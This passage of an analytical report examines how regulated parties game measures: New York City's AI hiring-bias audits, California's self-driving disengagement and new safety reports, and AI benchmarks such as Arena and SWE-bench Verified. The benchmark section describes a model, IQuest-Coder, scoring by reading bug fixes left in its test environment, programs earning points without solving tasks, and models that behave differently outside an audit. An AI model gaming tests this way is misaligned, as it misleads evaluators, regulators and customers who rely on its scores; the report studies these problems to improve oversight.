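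Wright and colleagues found that employers omitted 20 per cent of impact ratios on these grounds, mostly for Indigenous groups. The report must still give the number of applicants and the selection rate for an excluded group, so a determined reader could calculate the ratio.

### Choosing a model that passes

A vendor can also look for a version of its software that does well on the audit, though some of the gain will be luck. Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 40 per cent for men and 30 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.75. In an audit of 200 men and 200 women, the measured ratio would be 0.8 or higher by chance about one time in three. A vendor that tried five equally biased versions on separate samples would have more than an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one that passed.

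The vendor can also tune the software to the exact rule. For a tool that gives scores, the audit counts only how many people in each group are above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are above it, the ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview. A vendor could produce this result by raising the scores of women just below the median without changing the top of the ranking.

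Auditing each tool separately can also miss a disparity that builds up across several tools. Suppose an employer uses one tool to screen CVs, another to score an online test and a third to assess video interviews, and women pass each stage at 0.85 times the rate for men. Each tool is above the 0.8 threshold, but women pass the whole process at only 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.61 times the rate for men.

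Computer scientists have described ways to manipulate fairness audits, such as handing over a sample chosen to look fair or using a model that behaves differently outside the audit. No public evidence shows that employers in New York have done this, but Wright and colleagues could not determine whether the published ratios were accurate. They note that researchers have found false data from both firms and third-party auditors in pollution control, where penalties also depend on measurements. Employers in New York may have less need for such methods because they can avoid publishing a bad ratio.

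### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's summary of the review. This is stronger evidence of non-compliance than the students' search, because it suggests that the department missed problems even at companies it had chosen to examine. But a count of possible problems at a few dozen companies does not give a rate for the whole city.

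The department received only two complaints in those two years. It asks people who complain to name the tool and explain the suspected violation, which is hard for applicants who do not know that software rejected them. Those who did try to complain might not have got through, since the city correctly routed only three of the 12 test calls made by the Comptroller's staff. Enforcement matters most when employers have not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, but according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble with those cases.

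The city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists.

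On 1 October 2026 the department and two other city agencies declared that companies cannot blame an algorithm to escape responsibility for breaking the law, according to The Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). Separately, the New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees.

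It is too early to say whether these steps have increased compliance. WilmerHale cites Local Law 144 as an example of what the department enforces, but the large cases it describes are about delivery workers' pay. Data scientists could spot a suspicious pooled ratio, but they would have more trouble finding employers that publish nothing, because Local Law 144 itself gives the department no power to look for violations, according to Wright and colleagues. The steps also don't change the definition that lets employers opt out.

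### What the law achieved, and how Illinois differs

Despite these criticisms, Local Law 144 created a public record where none existed. Researchers can point to missing groups and suspiciously good ratios because some employers had to publish their audit results. The measure is also easy to calculate, since an auditor needs only counts of applicants and selections, not access to the vendor's model. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software their audit firm built to automate the required tests, but also raise concerns about the metrics and the reliability of the data.

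Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers consider what their tools do. One employer told them it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Avoiding the tools reduces algorithmic bias by definition, but it may or may not reduce discrimination, because the people who replace the software can be biased too, and the law does not require anyone to measure their bias.

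Illinois has taken a different approach since 1 January 2026, when its amended Human Rights Act made it a civil rights violation for employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, or to fail to notify employees that they use AI in those decisions. The National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that draft rules would require notice whenever AI influences or facilitates a covered decision. Under those rules, an employer could not avoid giving notice by setting a score's weight at 50 per cent. The Act also bans using postal codes as a proxy for protected groups.

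Illinois regulates the outcome, so improving a published ratio does not satisfy the law. But the amendments do not create a public record like New York's, so an applicant who suspects discrimination has to find evidence elsewhere. Enforcement also depends on someone bringing a case.

Other states have newer rules. California's civil rights regulations on automated employment decisions have been in force since October 2025, and Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use*. So Colorado has no enforcement record to compare with New York City's.

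New York employers now face both kinds of law. In December 2025 the state wrote into its Human Rights Law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even without intent. The National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that courts in the state had largely taken this view already, while the federal government has told its agencies to give such cases low priority. Together, these laws give employers a stronger reason to fix a biased tool, but they also make a bad audit riskier to publish. Some legal protection for employers that publish and then correct a problem could reduce this conflict, though it would have to lapse if they left the tool unchanged.

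Wright and colleagues propose extending the law to any system that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. They would also have employers file reports in a standard format in one public place. Both changes would make it harder for employers to avoid the measure unnoticed. Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio, though they admit that any number would be arbitrary. A minimum would stop an employer from lawfully using a tool with a published ratio of 0.33, but it would also increase the pressure to choose flattering data. The city would need to tighten its rules on pooling first, because the employer in the table would pass any minimum with a ratio of 1.0.

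## Replacing a safety measure: California's self-driving disengagement reports

New York City has kept its bias measure despite the ways around it, but California dropped its best-known safety measure for self-driving cars in April 2026. Since 2014, companies testing these cars on the state's public roads had reported disengagements, which are times during a test when the software stops driving because it detects a failure or because safety requires the test driver to take over at once. The goal was safe driving, and the metric journalists calculated from the reports was the average number of miles a company's cars drove per disengagement.

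### What companies reported

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits companies need to operate self-driving cars in the state. Every year, each company with a testing permit reported how far its cars had driven themselves, how often the self-driving system had disengaged, and the circumstances each time. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), which announced the figures for the year to November 2025, explains that the reports excluded simulations and tests in other states. They also excluded driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial service.

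The last of these gaps grew with the industry. Companies logged just over 9 million test miles that year, nearly half of them with no driver in the seat to take over. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's hearing background paper, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Most of those miles probably never appeared in a disengagement report.

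The DMV said the reports were not meant for comparing companies, but the press used them that way anyway. Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, reported that in 2019 Waymo averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement, Cruise 12,221, Zoox about 1,700 and Apple 118. Tesla reported a single 12-mile trip with no disengagements, which is a perfect record by this metric but almost no evidence of how well its cars drive themselves. Claims Journal called the data the only standardised measure of the technology available to the US public, which helps explain why people relied on it.

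### Raising the figure without a safer car

A company could improve its disengagement rate by driving on easier roads. If a car disengages once per 10,000 miles on easy roads and once per 1,000 miles on hard ones, the company would report about 10 disengagements after testing it for 100,000 miles on easy roads, and about 100 after the same distance on hard ones.

| Test | Easy miles | Hard miles | Expected disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
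|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original car, mixed roads | 50,000 | 50,000 | 5 + 50 = 55 | about 1,800 |
| Same car, mostly easy roads | 90,000 | 10,000 | 9 + 10 = 19 | about 5,300 |
| Better car, mostly hard roads | 10,000 | 90,000 | 0.7 + 60 = 60.7 | about 1,650 |

The first and second rows describe the same car, but the figure in the second is almost three times as high. In the third row, the improved car goes 50 per cent further between disengagements on both kinds of road, but its figure has fallen because the company now tests it on harder roads. Reporting each kind of road separately would fix this, just as reporting each job separately would fix the pooled hiring audits in New York.

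A company can also improve its figure by reporting fewer events. If the drivers of the original car take over 55 times and the company classes 30 of those takeovers as routine, it reports 25 and its figure rises to 4,000 miles.

The most dangerous way to lower the count is for test drivers to hesitate before taking over. Chris Urmson, the chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that measuring by disengagements creates an "odd incentive", because drivers feel pressure when deciding whether to step in. A careful driver who takes over in 20 doubtful situations adds 20 disengagements, but if the driver waits instead, the car may handle 19 of those situations and crash in the other.

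Drivers' judgement strongly affected the data. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a US Department of Transportation study, found that human drivers initiated an average of 86 per cent of the disengagements reported for 2022 and 2023, sometimes purely out of caution.

There is good evidence that companies reported inconsistently. Khan and colleagues found distinct descriptions of what happened in only 4 per cent of reports, and noted that the DMV had never supplied standard categories. They also describe an earlier study of 159,840 disengagements between 2014 and 2018, in which two companies reported about 147,000. Such a large gap suggests that those companies counted disengagements differently from the others, though they may also have had worse software.

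The evidence of deliberate gaming is much weaker. Fenwick (2020), a law firm commentary, reports that some companies accused competitors of choosing easier miles over time to make their software appear to improve, but it names no companies. Urmson described a pressure but no specific incident. The closest documented case of avoidance comes from Claims Journal, which reports that Arizona and Florida became testing hubs partly because they did not require disclosure. Testing there would have let a company do its most difficult driving without having to report disengagements, though companies also had other reasons to go.

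Companies also had an interest in discrediting the metric. Waymo said it gave no relevant insight into its software, and Cruise's founder called it "woefully inadequate" for most purposes. Jim McPherson, a lawyer specialising in self-driving vehicles, thought some of these objections were valid but others seemed disingenuous, because the companies that complained about missing context could have explained their own disengagements better.

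### What the DMV adopted instead

The new rules took effect on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports did not provide "meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine interventions. Companies and other stakeholders had asked for a narrower measure, which counts only takeovers caused by a system failure. They argued that it would spare companies from reporting events unrelated to safety.

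This explanation is a little odd, since the old definition already covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. If companies were reporting routine interventions, they found it hard to tell which takeovers were needed for safety, and the new measure relies on a similar distinction.

The reporting duties below come from California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and the hearing paper. Four of them begin on 26 August 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect on 28 April.

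| Measure | What companies report | Start |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | 26 August 2026 |
| Immobilisations | Each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to drive or retrieve it | 26 August 2026 |
| Hard braking | During testing, any braking above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second that cuts speed by 3 metres per second or more, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or higher | 26 August 2026 |
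| Miles travelled | Autonomous miles for each vehicle, under each permit | 26 August 2026 |
| Collisions | The full crash report that federal rules require, for testing and commercial service | 28 April 2026 |
| Police notices | Each notice from an officer who sees a self-driving car break a traffic law | 1 July 2026 |

The hearing paper gives 1 January 2026 as the start date for police notices, but the rule itself says 1 July.

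Companies applying for a permit must also describe their safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk. They have to cover 14 subjects, including cybersecurity and remote assistance. They must also complete at least 50,000 miles at each stage of testing for most cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

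The last major change gives the DMV more ways to act on this information. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it had done so to just two companies. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50 per cent cut in the fleet. It can now order a smaller fleet, a smaller area, shorter hours or a driver in the car, and it lifts the restriction once the company shows that it has fixed the problem. These powers make it easier for the DMV to act on early signs of trouble, but they also give companies more reason to keep those signs out of their reports.

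### How companies could game the new measures

The new report on system failures is better than the old one. Companies must file it monthly, choose causes from a fixed list, give the location and describe the event in plain language. They must report a failure even if a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened, which removes one excuse for leaving it out. The DMV can also ask for sensor data from the 30 seconds before a failure.

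But the company is still the first to judge whether a takeover followed a malfunction. Khan and colleagues found that prediction errors, such as misjudging where another driver was going, were the most common known cause of disengagements, at about 24 per cent. A company could argue that software which misjudges a cyclist has made a mistake but is working as designed. The DMV could disagree, because the definition includes "degraded" performance, but it would first have to learn about the takeover.

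Driving on easier roads would also still improve a company's figures. Companies must report where each failure happened, but they have to report mileage only by vehicle and permit. Anyone dividing failures by miles would get the same misleading improvement as in the example above. The DMV could prevent this by also collecting mileage by type of road.

Reporting immobilisations fills a serious gap, because the DMV had been learning about stuck cars from social media and the news. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. However, many of these stops might not count under the new rule. A stop is an immobilisation only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely, and a remote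 assistant only gives the software advice or a new instruction. A company could keep its count down by leaving a car in the road until an assistant gets it going, instead of sending someone to move it. But the reporting form lists an assistant's command as one way to clear a car, so the DMV may interpret the definition more broadly.

Outsiders can also raise the count. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, which alone could make a company's figures worse.

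The braking measure has a sharp threshold, so engineers could tune a car to stay just below it, as some carmakers tuned engines for emissions tests. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) needs about 29 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, and about 41 metres at 4.9. The gentler stop needs no report, but the extra 12 metres could be enough to hit someone. Even without gaming, the count is ambiguous because it includes both necessary hard braking, such as for a child, and mistaken hard braking, such as for a shadow. Companies must report what object the car detected, which should help the DMV tell these cases apart.

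Braking is still worth watching, because a car that brakes for no reason can cause a rear-end collision, even though the driver behind is usually legally at fault. The hearing paper cites a study in which 58 per cent of the self-driving crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Federal regulators investigated Cruise over such braking and closed the case after the company corrected its software.

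Collisions are harder to hide than the other events because they often involve another driver, a police officer or an insurer, but a company can still mislead a regulator about what happened. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging.

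Police notices come from outside the company, but their number depends on how closely officers watch. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV. The hearing paper points out that police have no clear way to check whether the DMV received the notice, and that the notices carry no set penalty.

A safety case has no single number for a company to raise. The company could still choose favourable evidence, especially since it submits a description of the evidence rather than all of the underlying material. The DMV can consult outside experts to look for omissions. This relies on human judgement and gives officials the discretion that metrics usually limit. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", and companies objected that the DMV's version of a safety case is broader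 than the industry standard. They also worried about showing trade secrets to outside experts.

The blog also objects that the reporting duties overlap with federal ones. This objection is weak for collisions, because California accepts reports in the federal format and only requires sending them to a second place. It is stronger for braking and immobilisations, which need new records. The overlap also protects the data, because California will keep requiring crash reports even if the federal government stops.

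### Comparing crash rates

Crashes measure safety much more directly than any of these warning signs. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* reports on Waymo's peer-reviewed research, which covers more than 220 million miles without a human driver. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 93 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians.

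The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, broadly agrees. It found that Waymo had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's own injury figure covers only serious injuries. Both figures rely on mileage data that Waymo provides voluntarily.

Even that data needs adjusting for a fair comparison. About half of all crashes involving human drivers go unreported, according to IIHS, whereas self-driving companies must report even minor ones. If human drivers had 100 crashes over some distance and reported 50, a robotaxi fleet with 50 crashes over the same distance would appear no safer, although it had crashed half as often. To adjust for this, IIHS discarded roughly a quarter of Waymo's reported crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads, or would not have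 been reported to the police. After these exclusions, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind police would normally record than human drivers did.

This is strong evidence about Waymo, but not about its competitors. Federal rules have required companies to report crashes since 2021 but not the miles they drive, and the other companies do not publish their mileage. The federal database contains 1,352 crashes in California and 237 in Texas, a difference that mostly reflects where companies operate. IIHS wants regulators to make all companies disclose their mileage, and Waymo supports better reporting. California's new reports could provide the mileage of every company in the state, if the DMV publishes them. The rules let companies mark business information as confidential, so outside researchers may not see everything.

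Crash rates also arrive too late to replace the other measures. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lets most companies apply to run a driverless service after 50,000 miles of driverless testing. A company whose cars averaged one injury crash per 17,000 miles would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing that distance without one. A regulator deciding on a small company's permit therefore needs signs of danger that occur more often than injuries, and those signs are the easiest to game.

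### What two years of data could show

By the end of August 2028, the DMV should have two years of monthly reports. A fall in crashes over that period would not show that the new measures had helped, because the software is improving anyway. The new measures are also hard to compare with the old one, because there is probably no period with both. The latest annual report ends in November 2025, nine months before the new monthly reports begin.

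A better test is whether each company's rates of system failures, immobilisations and hard braking in the first year predict its crash rate in the second, on similar roads. If they do not, the DMV's new measures are also poor proxies for safety. Most companies drive too few miles for this test, so researchers would probably have to include minor crashes and compare different areas where Waymo operates. Both steps need mileage by area, which the rule does not require companies to report.

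The DMV could also compare companies' reports with records that the companies do not control, such as emergency calls and insurance claims. If reported immobilisations per mile halved while emergency calls about stuck cars stayed level, the companies would probably have changed how they classify stops. A cluster of braking events just under the reporting threshold of 5 metres per second squared would suggest that engineers were aiming to stay below it. To detect such a cluster, the DMV would need a sample of braking data from below the threshold.

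The DMV's decisions would also be evidence. If it used the monthly reports to restrict a fleet before a serious crash or a blocked ambulance, and the company's cars then did better on independent records, the change would have achieved something that disengagement reports did not. If the DMV imposed no restrictions, the result would be harder to interpret, because the cars could be safe, the reports could have missed the problems, or the DMV could have been reluctant to act.

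## Hidden and rotating tests: AI leaderboards and coding benchmarks

AI developers can improve their benchmark scores by choosing which version of a model to submit and which results to publish, much as a self-driving company could improve its disengagement rate by testing on easier roads. Developers may also train on web pages that contain the test questions, sometimes without knowing it. Evaluators have responded by hiding their questions or replacing them often.

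### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that has ranked AI models by public vote since 2023. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Because visitors bring new prompts every day, a developer cannot prepare by memorising a fixed list of questions.

The operators turn votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that people also use to rank sports teams. It gives each AI model the score that best explains its wins and losses, taking into account how strong its opponents were. If model A has a score of *a* and model B a score of *b*, the predicted chance that A wins is

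1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 per cent of the votes between them, excluding ties, and one that leads by 17 points should win about 52 per cent.

These scores are reliable only if the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the sample was not fair. Using records of 2 million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025, it found that Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, plus 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested 10 in early 2025, while academic labs apparently tested none.

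Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 had already caused a public dispute. Meta advertised a high Arena score for an experimental version tuned for conversation, but gave the public a different version to download. Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer and that they would update their rules.

Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena, and they began the study because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few votes. That gave them a motive to find fault. However, much of their data is public, and they tested their main claim on Arena itself.

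### Why the best of many tries looks too good

An Arena score has a margin of error because it comes from a limited number of votes. If a company submitted identical copies of one model, their scores would differ only by chance. With a standard deviation of 10 points, a single copy's score would be right on average, but the best of three would be about 8 points too high on average, the best of ten about 15, and the best of 27 about 20.

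In March 2025 Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling the operators. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap. A company that published only the higher score would have gained several places through luck.

They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Some of that difference may have been real. If the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and chance adds error with a standard deviation of 10, the best measured score will be about 45 points above the average version. By the formula for noisy scores at the start of this report, about 36 of those points are real and 9 are luck.

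Even the real points show only that Arena's voters like the chosen version, perhaps for a chatty tone or long answers that a company's customers do not need. The total gain is also uncertain. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but in another they report about 50 points from testing 20.

The operators disputed the paper. They argued that it makes no sense to publish scores for unreleased models, since nobody outside the company can try them. They were more receptive to complaints about how often each model appears and said they would develop a new way to select models for votes.

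Their objection has some merit, because developers have good reasons to test unfinished models and a low score for an abandoned version is of little use to customers. But Arena could keep those scores private until the company releases a model from the same family, and then publish all of them. It could also discard the votes from private testing and score the released version only on new votes. That would remove the benefit of a lucky score in private testing, though the company would still have picked the version that Arena's voters liked best.

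### Coding benchmarks and leaked answers

Coding benchmarks seem harder to game because evaluators can run the code to check whether it works. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects. For each one, the model changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the bug is gone.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that this benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The company had found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It had also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark.

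The two faults make each other worse. If a test accepts only one way of writing a fix, a model that remembers the official fix will pass, while a capable model that writes a different one will fail. Among the highest scorers, an extra point may therefore reflect memory more than skill. OpenAI sells coding models and has an interest in which benchmarks people use, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, also rated SWE-bench Verified as flawed in September 2026.

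A model can also find the answers during the test. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. An outside developer discovered that the test environment contained each project's full history, including the later changes that fixed the bugs, which the model had read. Researchers at Berkeley have since shown that programs can earn points on such benchmarks without solving the tasks.

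Hiding the questions would not have stopped IQuest-Coder, because the answers were inside the test environment. An evaluator has to keep the answers and the scoring program where the model can't access them, and read some of the model's work to see how it got its score. Both precautions are routine, but flaws in a complicated environment are easy to miss, especially when the results look impressive.

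### Hiding questions

A hidden test makes memorisation harder, but it can still measure the wrong skills. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explores this problem by simulating a market of six AI developers and 51 groups of customers. The developers had varying levels of ability in six areas, including coding, communication and safety. Each of 13 benchmarks weighted these areas differently, and developers gradually learned which investments raised their scores. The researchers then compared each benchmark's scores with how satisfied the relevant customers were.

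When the simulated evaluator moved from public to hidden benchmarks, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks but grew on the few whose hidden versions gave more weight to skills that mattered less to customers. For example, if a model has 0.9 for coding and 0.5 for communication, customers who care equally about both would rate it 0.7. A public benchmark that gives coding 70 per cent of the weight would score it 0.78, and a hidden version that gives coding 90 per cent would score it 0.86, which is further from the customers' rating.

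Dave and colleagues offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and it should be treated only as that, because they chose the six skills and the customers' needs, and language models played some of the organisations. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it gives evaluators a reason to publish the share of a hidden test that covers each skill, even if they keep the questions secret.

Test questions are difficult to keep secret. Most evaluators test a commercial model by sending questions to its developer's servers, where the developer could record them. Singh and colleagues point out that developers receive Arena's prompts this way. An evaluator can ask for a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the questions. It can also ask to run the model on its own computers, but few developers will hand over their most valuable models.

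Repeated testing leaks information too. If an evaluator returns the number of correct answers, a developer can change one answer, submit again and learn whether the change was right. With enough submissions, the developer could reconstruct much of the answer key. Rounding the scores, or reporting only changes larger than the margin of error, would slow this down.

### Replacing questions

Evaluators can replace questions before developers learn too much about them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, set out a simple model of when a question is worth keeping. They express its power to distinguish between leading models as

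φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*),

where θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and *z* is how far developers or their models can already predict the question, from 0 to 1. The function φ is largest when difficulty and ability match. A well-matched question with *z* = 0.6 has only 40 per cent of its original value. A perfectly secret question that every leading model can answer has almost none, so secrecy cannot rescue a test that has become too easy.

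Models exceeded the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, after about 18 months. Esposito and Zhang argue that each replacement benchmark costs more than the last, because fewer and fewer people can write questions that the best models fail. Their data on more than a thousand professionals from micro1, a platform for expert labour, show a premium for work that requires difficult judgements. This makes it plausible that good questions are expensive, but they assume in their model that costs will keep accelerating.

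They also expect private organisations to spend too little on new questions, because a reliable benchmark benefits customers, investors and governments, but its maker receives only part of that value. They propose a protected pool of questions with published procedures, independent management and long-term public or quasi-public funding.

However, new questions do not necessarily require new skills. Arena's prompts change every day, yet Singh and colleagues found that training a model on old prompts helped it answer others of the same kind. When they raised the share of Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. It improved little on other tasks.

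This gives an advantage to companies whose models appear often. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 per cent of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7 per cent. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 per cent of a day's votes, compared with at most 3.3 per cent for one from the start-up Reka. Private testing widens the gap because companies collect more prompts with every extra version they test.

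Rotation also makes it harder to compare results over time. If a new model scores 60 per cent on this year's questions and an old one scored 70 per cent on last year's, nobody can tell which is better until someone tests both on the same set. Developers often withdraw old models, so evaluators need to test both while they are still available. Arena has a similar problem. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. The scores of those 205 models come from older prompts and opponents, but the site still ranks them alongside newer models.

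### Limiting the number of tries

Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena set a strict public limit on private versions, for example three at a time for each company, and permanently publish every score, including those of private versions. They also recommend that Arena retire proprietary and open models at the same rate, choose which models to show based on how uncertain their scores are, and list every model it removes.

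A limit of three versions at a time would reduce the advantage from any one round of testing, but it could do little over a year. A company that replaced its three versions every month would have 36 tries a year. In the earlier example with identical copies, the best of 36 would gain about 21 points from luck, slightly more than the best of Meta's 27. A limit per model release would work better, although a company could get around it by announcing more releases or submitting versions through a partner.

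Publishing every score is probably the stronger rule because it does not depend on choosing the right limit. If readers can see the scores of all 27 versions a company tested, they can discount the best result and tell whether the released version was typical or an outlier. The rule works only if Arena knows which anonymous models belong to the same company, but its operators already need that information to run private tests.

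### Reporting settings and repeating tests

A model's score also depends on the software around it, often called a harness or scaffold. This software gives the model its instructions and tools and controls what information carries over from earlier steps. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, according to The Decoder. Even on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions that needs no tools, one model scored between 74 and 80 per cent depending on the configuration.

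The largest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles that people can solve without training. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the same day. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory of earlier steps.

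The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the fair comparison with other companies' models, because all of them use the same harness. The higher figure, 99.9 per cent, is closer to what a customer could achieve with OpenAI's tools. But comparing it with a rival's score on the standard harness would credit Astra with an advantage that came partly from the software. A standard harness can also skew comparisons, because it may suit one company's model better than another's.

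Evaluators should also report which questions they left out. The Decoder notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure issues. A model that solved 334 of those 477 would score 70 per cent. If the evaluator counted the 23 missing problems as failures, it would score 66.8 per cent. Either rule can be reasonable, but scores should be compared only when they were calculated under the same rule.

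Disclosure alone leaves room for gaming, because a developer can try 20 harnesses and report the settings of the best one, whose score may be partly luck. A fuller report would include how many settings the developer tried and how it chose between them, just as a leaderboard should show how many versions a company tested.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance in January 2026 on choosing automated benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Buyers and other agencies can ask companies to follow the guidance, but it is voluntary, so a company can still publish a score without supporting details.

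Independent evaluators can check a published score by rerunning the test. This would expose some selective reporting, but a lower result does not prove that the developer cheated. Epoch AI ran GPQA-Diamond on the open model GLM-4.6 through 15 companies that host it. Accuracy was around 80 per cent with some hosts and below 40 per cent with others. The causes included cut-off answers and settings that hosts passed on incorrectly. New models tend to have more of these problems, so the first independent results, which attract the most attention, may also be the least reliable.

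### Who can check a hidden test

Keeping a test secret makes outsiders depend on its owner. Epoch AI developed FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and kept most of the problems unpublished. The Decoder reports that OpenAI secretly funded the benchmark. Epoch disclosed the funding in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on it for its o3 model. OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch was withholding a separate set from the company.

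There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a developer can gain from seeing a test without training on it, for example by learning which areas of mathematics to work on. OpenAI's competitors did not have that opportunity, and readers of the o3 announcement had no reason to suspect that OpenAI did. Prompt disclosure would have let readers consider this when judging the score.

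Secrecy can also delay the discovery of mistakes. The corrected version of FrontierMath that Epoch AI published in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Mathematicians might have found many of them sooner if they could have read the questions. But publishing a test does not guarantee that anyone will check it carefully. SWE-bench Verified was public, and still no major audit reported its faulty tests until 2026.

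An evaluator can disclose some information about a test while keeping the current questions secret. It can name its funders, say who has seen the questions, publish examples, and release full sets of questions after retiring them. It can also let outside experts inspect the current questions under a confidentiality agreement. These measures matter more when a company uses a test result as evidence of legal compliance, because a regulator or competitor may need to challenge it.

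### Publishing a rule that is harder to game

Another approach is to expect people to know the rule and design it so that knowing it helps them less. The economists Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight tested this in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) in Kenya, where lenders use phone data to decide how much credit to offer. Lenders usually keep their scoring rules secret and update them as borrowers adapt, a combination the paper calls the "industry approach".

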